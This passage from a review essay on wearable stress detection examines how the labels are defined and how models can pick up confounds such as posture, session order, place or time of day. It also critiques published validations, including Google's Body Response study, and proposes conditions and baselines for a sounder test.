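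The correction also depends on accurate reliability estimates. With the same invented values, the correlation of 0.56 between cortisol and heart rate would become 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. Either the two measures are more reliable than 0.5 and 0.6, or their errors are related, for instance because posture affects both. Even a valid correction doesn't make the labels themselves less noisy, so a model would still be trained on labels that match another measure only 51% to 58% of the time.

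### Which view of stress fits the results

Supporters of situation labels expect the average of every measure to rise when the stressor begins, and treat differences between people as variation around that effect. The Trier test results mostly fit this expectation, but they also show that a group's response poorly predicts an individual's. On an ordinary day, there is no schedule of stressors from which to assign labels.

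Bodily measures of stress don't always agree with each other, although supporters of bodily labels expect them to, and expect self-reports to be the measure that differs. In Ringgold and colleagues' study, cortisol and heart rate agreed fairly well, but alpha-amylase agreed with neither. Even two measures based on the same heartbeats can conflict. One of STREL's two rules labelled 10% of one man's seated time on his day off "stress", and the other labelled 100%. A higher reading also needn't mean more stress. Armario, Labad and Nadal write in *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity* that most bodily changes caused by emotional stressors don't reflect how intense the stressor was.

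If self-reports are the best measure, answers to different questions about feelings should agree with each other, and bodily signals should agree with them only loosely. Martinez and colleagues found this pattern. In their study, workers' daily stress ratings correlated at 0.64 with anxiety and 0.56 with negative mood. But each worker answered all the questions in the same survey, so some of this agreement may come from the shared method, as it did in the classmates' ratings that Campbell and Fiske examined.

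Supporters of pooling expect all the measures to correlate because one hidden state affects them all. Ringgold and colleagues' correlations for the speech are compatible with this: 0.56 between cortisol and heart rate, 0.26 between cortisol and the questionnaire, and 0.18 between heart rate and the questionnaire. Applied to these correlations, the three-indicator formula implies that the hidden state accounts for about 81% of the variance in cortisol, 39% in heart rate and only 8% in the questionnaire. Pooling these measures would therefore mostly estimate the bodily response, with felt stress contributing very little.

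The sceptics' view that the links differ between people and weaken when the setting changes fits the daily-life results best, especially the many students whose watch scores fell as their reported stress rose. The fit is incomplete, because heart-rate variability still predicted stress ratings in Martinez and colleagues' study after they accounted for anxiety and mood. Overall, the results look most like several partly separate responses that a harsh interview triggers together and an ordinary day triggers in varying combinations. Ringgold and colleagues similarly suggest that the components of the stress response may not be strongly or consistently coordinated and may vary with the demands of the situation.

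## Whether models learn the state or what comes with the label

Heart rate and stress questionnaire scores are only loosely related even during a Trier test, yet models trained on laboratory recordings often match more than 90% of their labels. One reason is that when labels are taken from the schedule, much more than stress changes with them. In a typical protocol, volunteers sit and read during the minutes labelled "not stress", then stand and talk to a panel during the minutes labelled "stress". Standing raises the pulse and talking changes the breathing, so a model can match the labels by detecting either one, and it probably will if that is easier than detecting stress.

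A model that learns what comes with the label instead of the state can do well in the laboratory and fail outside it. Suppose a model has in effect learned to detect speech, and the volunteers talked in every "stress" minute and in no other, so the model matches all the labels. An office worker then wears the device on a day when she talks in 30% of the minutes and is stressed in 10%, and the two are unrelated. The device raises an alarm in 30% of the minutes, and only one alarm in ten is correct, the same as if it fired at random. This can happen even if researchers keep every test person out of the training data and avoid the circular test of computing the labels from the model's own inputs.

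### When rest always comes first

The order of a session can also reveal the labels. Suppose every volunteer rests for ten minutes and then does mental arithmetic for ten minutes. Skin conductance starts at 2.0 microsiemens and rises by 0.05 a minute, whatever the volunteer is doing, because sweat collects under the electrodes. It passes 2.5 just as the arithmetic begins. A model that outputs "stress" above 2.5 matches every label, although it only measures how long the electrodes have been on. Testing it on a new person doesn't expose the problem, because the new person followed the same schedule.

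Changing the schedule does help. If the volunteers rest for another ten minutes after the arithmetic, the model labels those minutes "stress" too. It then labels only half of the calm minutes correctly, and its balanced accuracy drops to 75%. If half of the volunteers do the arithmetic first and the rest second, the model is right about one half of the group and wrong about the other, so it scores 50%.

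*Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (Amin, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a schedule with this weakness. Thirty-five students wore four devices at once: a Polar chest strap, a Garmin sports watch, an Empatica wristband and a Biopac, a laboratory recorder with wired electrodes. They rested for ten minutes, then went through three four-minute stressors (counting backwards in sevens, sudden loud noises and a hand in ice water) with five-minute breaks in between. The researchers labelled only the opening ten minutes as rest and left the breaks out of the comparison, so elapsed time alone would have separated rest from stress perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0.

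A model given heart data and skin conductance from the Biopac had a median AUC of 1.0 for arithmetic and 0.98 for all three stressors. With heart data alone, the medians were 0.76 and 0.78. The gain from skin conductance may be genuine, since Bosch's volunteers also had higher skin conductance during a hard memory task. But skin conductance is also the signal most likely to drift slowly. The students wore the electrodes during the breaks, so the breaks could have been used to test for drift. If skin conductance fell back to its opening level during each break, drift would be a poor explanation for the gain.

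### Rest on a different day

Kaya and colleagues made the order much less informative. Their six volunteers rested, cycled and were interviewed on separate days, in an order that varied between volunteers. The rest session also allowed quiet conversation with the researcher, so talking was a weaker clue to the interview. The model that used only wearable signals did well on exercise, recognising 96% of the ten-minute windows in which people were recovering from cycling. It did worse on the interview, missing half of the psychological-stress windows and labelling 42% of the windows from the recovery afterwards as rest.

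Adding cortisol raised recall for psychological stress from 50% to 83%, recall for recovery from the interview from 54% to 88%, and overall accuracy from 78% to 94%. The samples are very small. With 75-minute sessions and windows that don't overlap, the published figures are consistent only with a total of 90 windows, six of which were psychological stress, one for each volunteer. The model therefore identified five of the six stress windows with cortisol, up from three without it. Recovery had more windows, and the number identified rose from 13 to 21 out of 24, but those still come from the same six people.

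The cortisol values also contain information that no live device would have. The researchers took five saliva samples in each session and drew straight lines between them to give every window a value. If a sample taken 20 minutes into an interview is 0.4 nanomoles per litre higher than one taken at the start, the line puts cortisol 0.1 higher after five minutes, even if the true level stayed flat for the first 15. In this experiment cortisol did stay flat during the interview, so the model probably recognised the stress windows by the slope towards a sample not yet taken.

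A rise in cortisol is a better cue than posture because it is part of a stress response. But cortisol rose on the day of the interview and not on the other two days, so it distinguishes the sessions better than the minutes within them. A session's label may also not match how someone felt. On a scale from 0 to 10, the volunteers rated the interview session 4.8 on average and the rest session 2.2, but one rated the rest session 6 and the interview session 4.

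Kaya and colleagues conclude that wearable signals alone cannot reliably distinguish psychological stress from rest. Six healthy young adults are too few to establish that, and a larger training set might have helped the model. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that some of the high scores in other studies depend on cues that this design weakened.

### Recognising the place

Outside the laboratory, a model has no experimental schedule to recognise, but it could recognise places. Heng and Yavari (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion of Environmental and Physiological Data for Real-World Personalised Comfort Modelling*, ran into this problem when predicting comfort from much the same signals that stress researchers use. One of the two researchers, a 22-year-old man, recorded 18 sessions in Melbourne, at home and in a warehouse, a library, a café, a train and on walks. He wore a chest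 strap and a sports watch, kept a phone in his trouser pocket, and pressed a button on the watch whenever he became comfortable or uncomfortable. This gave 418 one-minute windows, 53% of them labelled comfortable.

In eight of the 18 sessions, his state never changed. A model that can recognise one of those sessions from the altitude, the weather or the direction of the magnetic field relative to the phone can label every minute of it correctly. Heng and Yavari warn that models can learn such "environmental fingerprints" instead of comfort, so they removed these inputs and the time of day. They then trained on 17 sessions and tested on the one left out. Only the ten sessions that contained both states could serve as tests.

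The best model had an average F1 of 0.456 over the two classes, with scores for single sessions ranging from 0.24 to 0.73. It classified about 48% of the test windows correctly, which is roughly chance. Heng and Yavari give no score for an easier split that puts minutes from the same session in both the training and the test data, so we can't tell how much fingerprints would have raised the score. They mention that F1 scores above 0.80 are common in studies that keep people in climate chambers.

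Removing the obvious clues to which session a minute came from left others in place. Wrist movement had the most influence on the model's output. The phone moved about twice as much in uncomfortable minutes as in comfortable ones, but mainly because of a few walks and trips through crowded places that the man disliked. Within single sessions, the relationship was weak or reversed. Sound was also among the most influential inputs, although its average level was nearly the same in comfortable minutes (78.0 decibels) and uncomfortable ones (77.4). Heng and Yavari left the sound level in plain decibels because it measures a real exposure. That is reasonable, but a train has a characteristic loudness as well as a characteristic altitude, so sound may still have identified the session.

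A week-long stress study can have the same problem. If a nurse has three stressful shifts, all on the same warm ward, a model can match her labels by detecting warmth.

### Context against physiology

Some researchers deliberately give the model context as well as bodily signals. Heng and Yavari summarise a field study of 23 people in which Mishra and another group of colleagues tried to predict everyday stress. The F1 was 0.502 with bodily signals alone, which Heng and Yavari call barely above chance, and 0.769 when the model also received context, including the type of activity and the time of day. Context alone did better than bodily signals alone. Heng and Yavari also cite Aqajari and colleagues, who raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.70 by adding contextual data from smartphones.

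Adding context to a model makes it more useful for predicting how people will answer a question about stress, but it also changes what the model measures. Suppose a man wears a device for equal lengths of working and evening time, and is stressed in 60% of the working minutes and 10% of the evening minutes. A program that reads only the clock, and outputs "stress" during working hours and "no stress" in the evening, matches 75% of the labels, with a balanced accuracy of about 77%. Yet it gives the same output for a stressful meeting and a quiet hour of filing, which he presumably bought the device to tell apart.

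Leaving time of day out of the inputs doesn't fully solve this, because physiological signals carry some of the same information. Pulse rises when people walk to work and falls when they lie on the sofa. A model given only heartbeats can therefore infer roughly what the wearer is doing, and part of its score can come from some activities being more stressful than others. A physiological model should therefore be compared with one that uses only context. If a model using a calendar and a step counter does as well as one using a chest strap, there is no evidence from that comparison that the chest strap detects anything more. Similarly, a model by Zhang and colleagues that used only a person's previous answer did better than their model with sensor data.

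### Testing on another laboratory's data

A cue that comes from one protocol should stop working when the protocol changes, so researchers can look for such cues by testing a model on data that someone else collected. In 2020, Mishra and colleagues trained a model on data from one study and tested it, without adjustment, on data from three others. Amin and colleagues, who continued the work, reported that models trained on data from Polar chest straps transferred better than models trained on data from Empatica wristbands.

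In the 2025 study, Amin and colleagues applied the earlier models unchanged to 35 new students. The table compares these models with ones trained on the new students, each time leaving out the student being tested. It gives median AUCs for distinguishing the opening rest from mental arithmetic.

| Device and signals | Trained on the new students | Trained on earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Polar strap, heart | 0.954 | 0.961 |
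| Garmin watch, heart | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| Biopac, heart and skin conductance | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Empatica wristband, heart | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Empatica wristband, heart and skin conductance | 0.953 | 0.723 |

Four of the five models lost no performance, which is the best evidence in this field that a stress model can still work after a change of people, laboratory and sometimes device. But the earlier models had also been trained on rest and mental arithmetic, so the task was the same. If the earlier sessions also began with rest, as laboratory sessions usually do, any cue from the order of tasks would have been present in both datasets, along with the bodily response. Adding the noises and the ice water lowered the scores of the heart-only models for the Polar and Garmin devices to between 0.73 and 0.75. Models trained on the new students scored 0.73 on both devices, so the harder stressors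 caused the drop, not the move to new data.

*Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models* describes a harder test, moving from laboratory data to daily life. The laboratory volunteers relaxed, played stressful games and recovered. Relaxation and recovery both counted as "not stress", which makes elapsed time a weaker cue. For the daily-life data, 27 people wore a wristband for two weeks and answered seven questions about stress roughly every three hours. The researchers trained two kinds of model on heart-rate variability. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, fell from an average F1 of 0.71 in the laboratory to 0.57 in daily life. A random forest stayed at 0.63, and the researchers conclude that it generalises better.

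The constant score hides a fall, because it averages the scores for two classes that moved in opposite directions:

| Random forest trained on | Tested on | Average F1 | F1 for stress | F1 for no stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Laboratory | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Laboratory | Daily life | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Daily life | Daily life | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Less than 7% of the daily-life windows had the label "stress", so a high F1 for "no stress" is easy to get on that data. For stress, the transferred forest had an F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.63 for a forest trained on daily life. The logistic regression's F1 for stress fell further, from 0.71 to 0.39.

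The largest transfer test covers emotion instead of stress. For *FEEL*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gathered 19 public data sets with skin conductance and pulse recordings, including WESAD and the hospital nurse data. They converted all the labels to two yes-or-no questions, whether the person was activated and whether the feeling was pleasant, and trained 16 kinds of model. Within single data sets, the best model for each had an average F1 of 0.64 to 0.68, depending on the question and the signals. When they trained on several similar data sets and tested on another of the same type, F1 was mostly around 0.5.

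They also trained models on data sets with one kind of label and tested them on data sets with another. The table gives the best F1 for each combination. In the first two rows, the test data came from an unseen data set with the same kind of label as the training data.

| Training labels | Test labels | Activated or calm | Pleasant or unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Situation | 0.55 | 0.61 |
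| Self-report | Self-report | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Situation | Self-report | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Self-report | Situation | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Situation | Expert ratings | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Self-report | Expert ratings | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Surprisingly, models do better on a different kind of label than on the kind they were trained on. Part of the explanation is that the researchers tried only two types of model in the first two rows, but reported the best of a longer list in the others. The high scores against expert ratings also come from a single data set of mock job interviews, in which 86% of the segments were "activated". If F1 there refers to the activated class, a program that always answered "activated" would score 0.92, higher than every model in the table's last two rows. The scores for transfer between situation labels and self-reports are more informative, and none exceeds 0.63. Singh and colleagues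 suggest that labels based on the stimulus miss what individual people feel.

Research on cognitive load has the same problem. The model that Das and colleagues cite did far worse across tasks than within one level of difficulty.

### Other explanations for the drop

Engineers can reasonably reply that a laboratory model may have learned the real bodily response and still fail in daily life, because the wristband gives a poorer signal than the laboratory's electrodes or because the new people respond differently. In the 2023 move from the laboratory to daily life, the stressors, labels, people and recording device all changed together. The drop in performance could therefore come from a model that learned only the protocol or from one that detects stress well through a good sensor.

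*Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* reports that models trained and tested on one person's data did significantly better than models trained on a group. *Large-scale wearable data reveal digital phenotypes for daily-life stress detection* describes five days of recordings from 1,002 people, on which a general model had an F1 of only 0.43. Bodily responses to stress differed strongly between people, and those with weak responses tended to report more depression, anxiety and stress. A general model that depends on a strong response would therefore tend to miss the people who most need it. But a personal model can learn that someone usually reports stress on Thursdays, and it would then score well on that person's other Thursdays without detecting the stress itself.

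Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. To isolate the device's effect, they can record the same people in the same session with several devices, as Amin and colleagues did. The students, stressors and order were identical, so differences between devices must come from the hardware or the processing. The earlier model for heart data and skin conductance was trained on Empatica recordings, yet it did almost perfectly on the Biopac and badly on the new Empatica recordings. For a quarter of the students, its AUC was about 0.40 or lower, worse than guessing. A simple device mismatch doesn't explain this pattern, and Amin and colleagues suspect that the quality of Empatica data varies between studies.

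Researchers can test what a model has learned by changing only the stressor and keeping the people, laboratory and device the same. In *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, Uendes, Antonides and colleagues did this with electrocardiograms from 127 adults. The volunteers did a reaction-time task called tone avoidance, added up numbers they heard, solved visual puzzles and spent one minute waiting to sing a song after learning that they would have to. Between these tasks they sat, stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed, all of which counted as "not stress". This made elapsed time a much weaker cue to the label than in a session whose only baseline is at the start.

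The main model had an AUC of 0.74 on 26 people it had not seen. It cleared 79% of the windows in which people stood but only 42% of those in which they walked or did housework, so more than half of the housework and walking counted as stress. The researchers then retrained it several times, leaving out one stressor each time, and tested it on the one it had never met:

| Stressor | AUC with the stressor in training | AUC with the stressor left out |
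|---|---|---|
| Tone avoidance | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Tone avoidance, repeated | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adding numbers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Adding numbers, repeated | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Puzzles | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Waiting to sing | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Leaving a stressor out of the training data lowered the model's score by between 0.01 and 0.08, so the model learned something that the stressors have in common. It rarely detected the wait to sing, whether or not that was in its training data, even though the volunteers' heartbeats sped up in that minute as consistently as in the tasks that produced the strongest responses. Uendes and colleagues then trained a model with the wait to sing as the only stressor, against the "not stress" periods, and it scored 0.76. They infer that waiting to sing produces a detectable response whose pattern differs from those of the other stressors, perhaps because it involves a fear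 of being judged.

The table could also mean that the model learned to recognise concentrated work instead of stress. The volunteers were working at something in every stressor except the wait to sing, so such a model would carry over from one mental task to the next and fail on the wait. The evidence for either reading is thin, since the wait lasted one minute per person, and the 95% interval for its AUC with the stressor left out runs from 0.48 to 0.64. The 0.76 isn't decisive either. If every volunteer followed the published order, the wait always came about 12 minutes into the session, straight after a break, and a model trained on it alone could have learned something about that moment.

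## How proxy-trained models are validated, and what an adequate test needs

Uendes and colleagues left a stressor out of the training data, which tests one way a model can match its labels without detecting stress. A company that sells a detector has several others to rule out. Google published its validation of Body Response, an algorithm that debuted on the Fitbit Sense 2 watch, in enough detail to follow the process from the first recording to the final score.

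### From a mock interview to a detector

*Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* reports two experiments with healthy Google employees. In the first, 45 people took the Trier test over a video call because pandemic rules kept them at home. They rested for 15 minutes, spent ten minutes hearing the instructions and preparing, and then did the interview and mental arithmetic for ten minutes in front of three expressionless judges, who were a recording that looked like a live feed. After a debriefing and a calming video, they rested for another 15 minutes.

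To check that the test had worked, the researchers asked participants to rate their stress from 1 to 5 after the instructions, after the arithmetic and at the end. Ratings after the arithmetic were about half a standard deviation higher than those after the instructions, and about 1.5 standard deviations higher than those at the end. The interview evidently stressed the group. But nobody gave a rating during the opening rest, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people were calm in the minutes conventionally labeled "not stress".

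The researchers saw signs of arousal in the recordings during the opening rest, at varying delays during the stressful phases, and well into the recovery. They therefore marked episodes of arousal by hand, regardless of phase. They found 74 episodes and labelled 1,028 of the 2,513 minutes "stress".

They then trained one model on the hand-marked labels and another on the conventional ones. The conventional labels gave better scores, with an AUC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.79 and 0.73 for the hand-marked labels. The researchers still chose the hand-marked version because they judged that the other model had learned "baseline shifts", which are lasting differences in level between the phases, and had missed how the signals change when a response begins. Their concern was reasonable, since a drifting electrode can also produce such shifts.

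The researchers based the hand-marked labels on the same kinds of signal that the model receives, so the 0.79 only shows how well the model reproduces their reading of the recordings. If someone's heart sped up during the opening rest because a parcel had arrived, the researchers could mark those minutes as stress, and the model would score a point for flagging them. They report no second annotator, so it is unclear whether another person would have marked the same episodes. Neither AUC shows which labels are better, because each compares a model with its own labels.

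The model outputs a probability of stress for each minute. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it detected 75% of the "stress" minutes and correctly classified 71% of the others. After testing what users preferred, the researchers raised the product's threshold to 0.72. The model then correctly classified 90% of the unstressed minutes but detected only 42% of the "stress" minutes.

### A week of ordinary life

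The second experiment compared the algorithm with self-reported stress. The same 45 people and 42 others wore a prototype watch for a week. Five to seven times a day, the phone asked them how stressed they had felt at a stated time, on a scale from 1 to 5, and for how long. A rating of 3 or more produced a "stress" label lasting up to an hour, depending on the reported duration.

Each night, a program also identified that day's rises in skin conductance. The wearer attributed each rise to heat or exertion, humidity, stress or an unknown cause, and only those attributed to stress received a "stress" label. Excitement was not an option, so someone who had sweated with excitement at good news had to choose between "stress" and "unknown".

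The answers are an independent reference measure because the model neither received them as input nor trained on them. The timing of the questions was less independent, because an older Fitbit detector, based on heart rate and heart-rate variability, triggered a prompt when it found signs of stress, provided that 45 minutes had passed since the last one. If 2 hours and 45 minutes went by without a prompt, the phone sent one at a random moment in the next 20 minutes. The nightly questions covered only rises in skin conductance, which is one of Body Response's inputs.

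This sampling can make a detector look more sensitive than it is. Suppose a woman feels stressed ten times in a week and her heart reacts in five of those episodes. The prompts reach four of the five episodes with a reaction, but only one of the five without. A detector that finds stress only when the heart reacts would then find four of the five labelled episodes, or 80%, but only five of all ten, or 50%.

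### Reading the field scores

The researchers report the first two columns below. The third is the score a program would get by ignoring the sensors and never raising an alarm.

| | Body Response | Same alarms at random times | Always "not stressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | – | about 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| F1 for stress | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 0.86 follows from the other published figures. Body Response found 47% of the stressed minutes and cleared 91% of the rest. If $p$ is the share of minutes with a "stress" label, accuracy is the average of those two figures, weighted by how common each kind of minute is:

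$$0.85 = 0.47\,p + 0.91\,(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.06/0.44$, or about 14%. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from 11% to 16%, and the same calculation for the three models that make up the algorithm gives 14%, 15% and 14%. A program that always answered "not stressed" would be right about 86% of the time, so the accuracy of 0.85 reported in the paper's abstract is no evidence that the watch detects stress. Balanced accuracy and F1 are more informative, but only when compared with their chance levels, which depend on how the researchers counted a success.

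People can't say to the minute when stress began, so Google counted an alarm as correct if it came within ten minutes of a "stress" label. Suppose a man reports at 15:00 that he has felt stressed for under five minutes, which gives a label from 14:57 to 15:00, and the watch raises an alarm from 15:08 to 15:13. Minute-by-minute scoring would give three missed minutes and five false ones. Under Google's rule, all three stressed minutes count as found, and the five false ones are not counted.

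The tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. Without it, a five-minute alarm at a random time overlaps that label only if it starts within a span of eight minutes. With it, the span is 28 minutes. Taken literally, the rule would give a perfect score to an alarm that never stopped, because the alarm would overlap every "stress" label and then be left out of the count.

To address this problem, the researchers moved each person's alarms to random times within the same day, kept their lengths, and recomputed the scores, repeating this 1,000 times. The average balanced accuracy was 0.63, well above the usual chance level of 0.50. This shuffle test is the best part of the validation. It would expose an alarm that never stops, because its score would be the same after the shuffle, and it shows how little the algorithm adds. The algorithm's score of 0.69 is a significant improvement over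 chance (p < 0.001) but covers only about a sixth of the distance from 0.63 to a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that the ten-minute cut-off is "somewhat arbitrary".

Even that margin may not all come from detecting stress. Shuffling spreads the alarms over the whole day, so an algorithm that fired mostly in working hours, when people might report more stress, could beat the shuffled version without distinguishing one working hour from another. The prompts may also inflate the margin. Body Response uses some of the same signals as the older detector, so its alarms probably cluster around the prompts whatever the wearer answers, and the scoring rule rewards an alarm near a "stress" answer more than it penalizes one near a "not stress" answer.

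The researchers could address both problems with a different shuffle, leaving the alarms in place and swapping the answers among prompts that the same person received at similar hours. If the score stayed at 0.69, the alarms would be tracking the timing of the prompts and the time of day.

The field test was also not done only on new people, because 45 of the 87 wearers had supplied the training data. Their interviews differ from their ordinary days, so this may have improved the results only slightly, but separate scores for the other 42 wearers would have shown by how much.

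### How much a tolerance window can change

The width of the tolerance window can reverse a conclusion. Skat-Rørdam, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events*, scored one set of predictions with windows of different widths. An alarm counts as correct if a labelled event lies inside the window around it, and an event counts as missed only if no alarm lies inside the window around it.

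The data came from three sets of Empatica recordings. In the first two, adults with alcohol use disorder and young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) pressed a button on the wristband when they felt stressed. In the third, an observer rated drivers' stress continuously with a slider. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, made the predictions. The table gives its F1 scores and, for the OCD group, the scores from random guessing.

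| Window | Alcohol use disorder | OCD | OCD, random guesses | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 seconds | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 minutes | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 20 minutes | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

For the adults with alcohol use disorder, the same alarms look worthless or impressive depending on the window. Scoring without a window is too strict, because a button press marks only a quarter of a second and an alarm one second later counts as an error. For the drivers, scoring with a window is too lenient. About 57% of their test data was labelled "stress", so random guesses scored above 0.7 with any window and matched the model's perfect score at 20 minutes. A 20-minute window is reasonable only when labelled events are rare, and readers can't judge it without the score for random guesses.

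A wide margin over random guesses isn't enough either. TimesFM forecasts a signal from its own past values. Here the signal was the stress label, so the model received the button presses of the previous eight and a half minutes along with the sensor data. With the 20-minute window, every one of its alarms in the alcohol group fell near a press, although the windows around the 319 presses cover at most 8% of the roughly 1,330 hours of test data. This is the pattern to expect from a model that mostly repeats recent presses, since one that relied on the sensor data would surely raise a few alarms elsewhere. Skat-Rørdam and colleagues acknowledge that past labels may have raised the model's output around the presses. This does little harm to their comparison of scoring methods, which was their subject, but the 0.80 can't support a claim about stress detection.

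### How common independent checks are

Unlike Google's field test, some studies have no reference measure for stress. *Photoplethysmography Enabled Wearable Devices and Stress Detection* (Namvari, Lipoth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 stress studies that used optical pulse sensors, the kind found in watches, and recorded what each treated as ground truth. Five reported none. Four used only an electrocardiogram, which Namvari and colleagues point out can show that the optical sensor measures heartbeats correctly but not that the wearer is stressed. Eight relied on ratings or questionnaires, one combined a rating with blood pressure, one used the WESAD dataset, and one measured cortisol.

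In public data sets, the label usually comes from the experiment's design. Chatzaki and Tsiknakis (2025), in *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals*, found 32 open data sets usable for studying stress, 11 of which had stress as a main aim. Only one, MMSD, used cortisol to support its labels. They list whether the induction method worked as one of the field's remaining problems.

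Cortisol appears slightly more often in studies that recruit their own volunteers, but for a different purpose. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* (Kargarandehkordi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 29 such stress studies. Four of them used cortisol, and in all four it helped to make the labels. A study that labels by cortisol still needs something else to check the labels against. One of the 29 used a rarer kind of outside source, comparing a wristband's output with caregivers' observations of six people with dementia. Those observations depend on neither the sensor nor the wearer's own account.

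The most recent count suggests that the problem persists. In *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students, published from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 97 used standard stress tasks and 11 trained their models on self-reports from phone surveys. One data set used exam grades as a proxy for students' stress. Existing data were used in 84 studies, about 67 of which used WESAD, so about half of the reviewed studies rely on the same 15 people. High scores from those studies are closer to repeats of one test than to separate tests. If something in WESAD's schedule reveals the label, every model trained on it can learn that cue.

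The review also lists how 36 studies that compared algorithms divided their data. Four tested on people the model hadn't seen, and one used a grouped split, which usually serves the same purpose. Six used "leave-one-out" testing, which may or may not have left out a whole person. The other 25 used ordinary splits or have no entry, so the table doesn't show that they kept training and test participants separate. Only four of the 134 studies justified their sample size.

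These reviews cover some of the same studies, so their counts can't be added together, and a table may omit a check that a paper mentions only briefly. Still, their findings agree with those of Sharma and colleagues, who reviewed 34 studies in everyday settings and found possible leaks between training and test data in more than half.

### Conditions that separate the explanations

A good test includes situations in which a stress detector and rival models should behave differently. The table gives the expected behaviour of three idealised models that would all do well on the usual comparison between a Trier test and quiet rest.

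| Situation | Model that detects stress | Model that detects arousal | Model that detects talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with hostile judges | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Same interview with friendly judges | no alarm | few alarms | alarm |
| Exciting game | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Cycling | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Waiting silently to sing | alarm | alarm | no alarm |

A model that has learned speech or posture instead of stress would mislabel the friendly interview as stressful and the silent wait as calm. A model that has learned activation in general would mislabel the game and the bicycle as stressful. Varying the order would expose a model that has learned how long the electrodes have been on. Researchers have already used most of these conditions, including Ringgold and colleagues' friendly judges and Kaya and colleagues' bicycle. In PASS, one of the data sets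 in Chatzaki and Tsiknakis, 48 people pedalled at three speeds while playing either a calm game or a survival game, which separates the effect of exertion from that of the game. The labels are "neutral" and "stress", but a survival game may thrill some players, so researchers need to ask them how they felt.

An adequate test therefore checks whether each person was in the state, using ratings taken before and during the stressor. Without this check, a low score could mean either that the model failed or that a quarter of the volunteers were never stressed. The check also identifies the people who did not respond to the stressor. A good score on them would mean that the model was detecting the procedure.

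Filtering out confounds is a weaker safeguard than testing for them. Body Response ignores heart rate when another algorithm is at least 80% sure that the wearer is exercising, and it has filters for water on the sensor and for a loose strap. These measures reduce false alarms, but they don't distinguish a stressed runner from a relaxed one, and no filter removes excitement. According to Sathyanarayana and colleagues, van der Mee and colleagues found that Garmin's stress score was related to students' positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not to their tense negative moods. A laboratory test that compares a stressor only with rest would not reveal this pattern.

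### References and baselines

The reference measure must not appear in the labels or the model's inputs. Otherwise, the model could match it just by relearning a formula. For felt stress, the measure could be ratings people give when prompted at random times, so that the signals don't determine which moments are sampled. For the hormonal response, it could be cortisol, at least for a session as a whole.

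Researchers also need to know how consistent the reference is. By the formula for correlations between unreliable measures, a detector that tracked the state perfectly would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with a rating whose reliability is 0.5. A correlation of 0.3 is less than half the maximum if that maximum is 0.71, but close to it if the maximum is 0.35. Asking two questions at each prompt would help researchers estimate the rating's reliability.

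Testing a model on new people rules out the explanation that it recognises individuals. A model can pass that test and still fail on new stressors, which are needed to rule out the explanation that it recognises one task. In daily life, testing in a new workplace serves the same purpose as testing on a new stressor.

Researchers can rule out explanations that involve no physiology by comparing a model with simple programs. A program that always gives the same answer shows how much of the score comes from stress being rare, and it matches Body Response's accuracy. A program that reads only the clock, the calendar and a step counter shows how much comes from routine, and one that repeats the wearer's last answer shows how much comes from habit. Randomly timed alarms show how much comes from the tolerance window. Researchers should choose the window and the alarm threshold before they see the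 test scores, because the OCD results above range from 0.00 to 0.46 when only the window changes.

The output's name should match what the tests support. Body Response's results support something like "bodily arousal in adults sitting through a video interview", though the researchers identified the arousal by eye. For daily life, they support the claim that its alarms coincide with reported stress somewhat more often than alarms at random times do. Claiming that it "detects stress" would require testing it with the exciting game and the friendly interview, which the study didn't include.

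### What each view would accept

Researchers who label by situation have a reference, because the experimenter knows what happened. They would be satisfied if a detector could tell the hostile interview from the friendly one in new people, and could also detect a stressor absent from its training data. Weak agreement with ratings on an ordinary day would concern them less. In Google's study, they would look first at the AUC of 0.87 that the team set aside, and ask for a friendly session to test whether baseline shifts really explain it.

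Defenders of bodily thresholds would accept the hand-marked episodes as roughly the right target but reject the self-reports as a test, since paramedics can feel fine while their bodies show strain. They would want to check the model against a separate bodily measure, such as cortisol or the electrical recordings of the heart's ejection that Laborde and colleagues recommend. STREL's comparison with the Kubios index wouldn't qualify, because both use the same heartbeats.

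For people who define stress as a feeling, only Google's field test is relevant, and it passed narrowly, with 0.69 against 0.63. They would accept a detector whose alarms tracked a person's own ratings at randomly chosen moments more closely than the calendar does.

People who pool indicators would look for modest agreement with several references whose errors have different causes, such as a rating, a cortisol sample and a colleague's observation, rather than rely on any one of them. Google's researchers take this view of their input signals, but the field test uses only the wearer's self-report as its reference.

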